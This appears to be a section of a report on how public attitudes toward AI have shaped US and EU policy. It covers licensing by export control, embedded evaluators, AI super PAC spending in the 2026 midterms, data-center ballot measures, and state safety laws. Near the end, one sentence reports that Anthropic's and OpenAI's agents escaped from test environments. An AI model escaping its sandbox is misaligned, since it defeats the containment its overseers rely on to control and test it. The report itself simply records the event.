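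Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralized", among other words. Buterin put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, but he also feared that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else, so he didn't think it was safe to give control to a government or a single company. He likes technology as much as most accelerationists do, but he wants people to speed up the kinds that protect them without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters to stop epidemics and software that is hard to hack.

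Better defences may not be enough against a very capable AI. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested liability as a first step and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a rival's chips while keeping their own running. This addresses one reason for distrust, but governments and chipmakers would first have to agree to build the system.

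There is indirect evidence that people who trust the government and distrust companies favour licensing. They would presumably be more willing than others to let officials slow a company down, and Bullock and colleagues' results fit that. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were more supportive of government rules. But neither team asked about licences, and someone might want strict government standards without wanting officials to approve each model.

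Self-regulation has less support than the table suggests. In the seven-country experiment, even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred rules written by governments. Some of them must have trusted governments too, so this doesn't show what people who trust only companies want. Preferences also depended on how AI was used. People had no clear preference between government and company rules for workplace AI, but they preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare.

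Brazilians' slight preference for rules written by companies is harder to explain with the model of corrupt regulators, which predicts that people in low-trust countries will turn to the state. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives where governments are less able to regulate complicated technology. Their suggestion fits the theory of relative trust, but one country's small preference is weak evidence for that theory.

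The German study offers some evidence that people who trust both government and companies favour information, labels and incentives. Support for these measures rose with trust in technology companies and with belief in politicians' competence. The measures make sense to someone who expects officials to choose sensible standards and companies to follow them without being forced.

The table is least useful for people who distrust both government and companies. Navigator's 48% for independent experts is consistent with support for outside audits, but it includes people with every combination of trust, not only those who distrust both. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 polls found large majorities for making companies liable for harm, but also that more people opposed than supported releasing powerful models openly. People can distrust both companies and governments and still not want everyone to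 have access to these models.

The table also leaves out what may be the most popular choice in this group, slowing AI down or banning its most powerful forms. In the 2023 survey, people with less trust in governments, in companies or in AI tended to support slowing AI more. Buterin found something similar in nine Twitter polls. In each, a majority preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group control it, whether that group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are far from a random sample, but their answer makes sense because a person who trusts nobody to manage a dangerous technology has a reason to want less of it. A distrustful person who sees little danger has more reason to choose open models.

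### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government came close to licensing AI models without passing a law. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

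The government had shown that it could remove even a leading company's model from the market, which could reassure people who trust officials more than companies. Someone who distrusts officials could reply that the same power lets officials punish a company they dislike and leave a more dangerous competitor alone.

Clear public criteria would help outsiders judge which view is closer to the truth. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a model's dangers might help people misuse it. The government could still publish who makes the decision, what kinds of danger count and how a company can appeal.

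The episode also shows why people who support licensing in principle may stop supporting it after a particular decision. Whether they approve of the real system will depend partly on who is in power and whose model the government blocks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside audits seem to solve this problem because they don't rely on officials or a company's own word. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside the companies in autumn 2026, as Amodei had proposed in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six METR staff members had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

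OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but METR has less power. Bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't send them away. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Because the companies let evaluators in voluntarily, they can presumably decline to renew the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid upsetting them.

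Even so, the arrangement is an improvement on self-regulation. A company would find it much harder to hide a serious problem from six people who work in the building than from an outsider who tests a finished model. If it removed an important finding, the evaluators might resign or say so publicly. How much this reassures people who distrust the companies should depend on how often the companies use their powers to redact and delay, and on whether the evaluators can say when they do.

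There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

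AI companies could copy some of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because experts don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the factories. People who prefer independent experts because they distrust the government may therefore still need the government to act on what the experts find.

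## Have these attitudes changed elections and law?

Public worry about AI has so far changed American election campaigns more clearly than American law. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, politicians in both parties became more sceptical of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The AI industry's largest political network then lost the races where it spent the most. But Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats, partly because of prices and President Trump's unpopularity, so it is hard to tell how many votes changed because of AI. Three states have passed safety laws for the most powerful models, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

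### Who spent what

AI donors worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry network, supports light regulation and one national law that would override state AI laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

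The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind it. Gage distinguishes these safety donors from "AI populists", who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spend against candidates in the hope of making the industry's support a liability.

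| Group | Main backers | Spending on candidates | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $37.6 million | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | $26.4 million | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | About $5 million spent or announced by mid-October | All ten targets lost |

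The first two totals come from campaign-finance filings. Public First's total is the sum of $18.5 million from its Democratic arm (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026)) and $7.9 million from its Republican arm (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026)).

Gage puts spending by the whole industry side at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups. The industry figure looks too low. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $18.8 million (Transformer's *Think Big* (2026)), its Republican arm spent $16.3 million, and a group it formed late in the campaign to support candidates friendly to data centers spent $2.5 million, which adds up to $37.6 million. So the industry's opponents probably outspent it by a few million dollars rather than by $16.5 million. The corrected total for both sides is about $82 million, close to the $79 million across 68 seats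 that Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The filings don't show everything, because both networks have nonprofits that needn't name their donors. Public First's nonprofit says it has raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used on elections. But the same nonprofit gave more than $20 million to the network's super PACs. A restricted gift can free up a group's other money for elections, so the condition may have made little difference. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs used shell companies to hide whom they were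 paying.

### One primary in Manhattan

More than a third of the two networks' money went to one Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg (2026) puts the total at $27 million, which may include spending by allied groups.

Bores lost after Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher rebuked both companies for taking such an interest in the seat. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

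The industry then became more careful. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. Although the network had set out to punish supporters of regulation, it spent $200,000 to help re-elect a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. This suggests that it had noticed the public mood.

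### Candidates and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, more than it spent on any other candidate in the general election. Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother's Senate seat in South Carolina in July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

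The populist groups had the best record. Gage counts 11 defeats for their 11 targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they targeted ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained so many seats that year that a group that had simply picked vulnerable Republicans would also have done very well.

Public First's results show how much party mattered. It supported candidates from both parties who favoured AI safeguards. All four of the Democrats Gage lists won, but four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future. If AI had decided these races, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better.

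The tenth populist target, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat, so the wave can't explain his defeat. But he represents a Los Angeles district, and one result there is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost in its early count were AI boosters. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Whether boosters lost unusually often depends on how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If 85% were, about 13 of any 15 chosen at random would be boosters. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts to see whether the boosters lost more votes than the others since the previous election.

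### Fifty-six percent or one percent

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. In October, Navigator found that 21% of people put AI among their five priorities, which falls between the other two figures, as one would expect. The 56% probably exaggerates AI's influence, because it is easy to call one more issue important, and because someone can weigh an issue heavily and still vote for their usual party.

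The 1% figure doesn't rule out an effect of AI on the results, either. If 1% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by two points. In late October a New York Times/Siena poll had Graham and Andrews tied at 48%, so even a switch that small might have mattered. But nobody knows whether the people in Buchanan's 1% switched, and many of them may have been Democrats already.

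AI could also have influenced votes through other issues. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek, far more than all the AI super PACs spent on candidates. Many of these advertisements were about higher electricity bills and favours for rich companies. A voter persuaded by one might well have told a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote.

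### Opposing a data center is different from fearing AI

In the clearest result of the day, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centers across ten states. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to require reviews of data centers and other large developments.

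These places weren't typical, because people are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where a project has already caused an argument. Even so, 40 out of 41 is remarkable, and a Gallup survey in May had found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

The measures show little about fear of advanced AI. A data center can raise electricity bills, use scarce water and take up farmland whether it runs a chatbot or stores photographs. Attitudes toward data centers and AI can also change separately, as they did in Annenberg's surveys, where opposition to local data centers rose while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

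The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless", and some feared they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters "felt like the world was spinning faster" and beyond their control. None of this measures how much of the opposition came from such feelings.

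Voters' decisions could affect the pace of AI, whatever their motives. A company refused by one town will probably build its data center somewhere else, but if hundreds of towns refuse, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive, which would slow the training of large models. Many people who urge caution would welcome that, but it would be a crude safeguard because it would slow a hospital's AI as well as a dangerous one.

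### How far apart the parties are

Most Republican and Democratic voters agree that AI is developing too quickly. They agree less about the risk of human extinction. YouGov has found that concern about it is growing among liberals but not among conservatives.

These results differ partly because some questions leave almost no room for a party gap. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, only 8% chose no regulation. If 45% of the sample were Republicans, and everyone who chose no regulation was a Republican, that would still be only 18% of the Republicans. The institute's wording favoured the standards, so it probably made the parties look more alike than they are. When the alternative to standards was a ban, 21% chose the ban, which leaves more room for a party gap.

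A survey question can also remind people of their party, as Pew's question about trusting the United States to regulate AI did. Party may explain part of the link Navigator found between economic pessimism and anxiety about AI, because many of the pessimists are Democrats when the president is a Republican.

Legislators in the two parties differ mainly on data centers. In Newsweek's scorecard, the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97. Trump had made data centers part of his economic programme, and in August he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the local votes. If he is right, Republican politicians had moved further from their voters on data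 centers than on anything else in the scorecard.

Some politicians changed their positions on data centers before the election. Husted had welcomed them to Ohio as lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, and he lost his seat. Mamo said that two governors, Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had also become more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. These changes are better evidence of public influence than the election results, because the politicians made them while they still needed votes. But the changes were mostly about electricity bills and land.

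A few candidates campaigned on the risk of an AI catastrophe. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligence. He beat his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, who had about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group. A candidate can therefore take this position in a closely contested state and still win, but because Democrats did well that year, the result doesn't show that the position gained El-Sayed votes.

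### The president says no

Most Americans want independent safety standards even if AI slows down, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

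The next day Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June. Trump therefore accepts some restrictions on AI companies, but seems to object to rules that would also bind the president.

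Public opinion has limited power over the president, partly because the Constitution bars him from a third term. Majorities can also want something for years without getting it if they care more about other issues. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state policy on 39 questions in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). Policy responded to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

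### The states and the proposed ban

States have done more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

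These laws fit what the public says it wants, but the recent surge of concern probably did not produce them, because the governors of California and New York signed theirs in 2025, when few voters yet considered AI a priority. Legislators may still have known that voters would approve, or worried about AI themselves. Democrats also control the government in all three states, so party could explain the laws at least as well as public opinion.

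In September 2026, after that year's alarm over AI, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the boldest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use.

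The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but they would need two thirds of both chambers to overcome a presidential veto. Many voters would also prefer mandatory standards to a ban.

### Europe's stricter law and calmer public

The European Union fits poorly with the idea that worry produces regulation, which implies that the most worried countries should have the strictest laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations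 of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments.

The Commission proposed this law in April 2021, before most Europeans had heard of a chatbot like ChatGPT. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations that ended after ChatGPT's release, so public concern may have influenced those rules. But between 2022 and 2025, as the EU made its rules stricter, people in Germany and France, its two largest countries, became more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

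Institutions may explain more of the contrast. The EU has long regulated products across a single market, and its Commission can propose a law without an election. An American bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The same level of worry could therefore lead to a law in the EU but not in the United States.

### Testing whether attitudes change policy

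Daniel Butler and David Nickerson showed in 2011 how to test directly whether public opinion changes legislators' votes. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a coming vote in the state legislature, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

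A similar experiment on an AI bill would be much better evidence than anything from the midterms. It would also help to know whether politicians change position after opinion shifts in their own district, and whether they do so on safety tests and audits as well as electricity costs. Studies of Americans' attitudes to AI mostly cover only what voters want, and election coverage mostly starts from the results, so neither says much about how those attitudes affect who wins or what politicians do.

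State laws passed in the next few years may offer a rougher test. If Republican-controlled states pass laws like Illinois's, party control will be a less likely explanation for them. If only Democratic-controlled states do, even though voters in both parties say they want such rules, voters' worry about AI probably matters less than which party they elect for other reasons.
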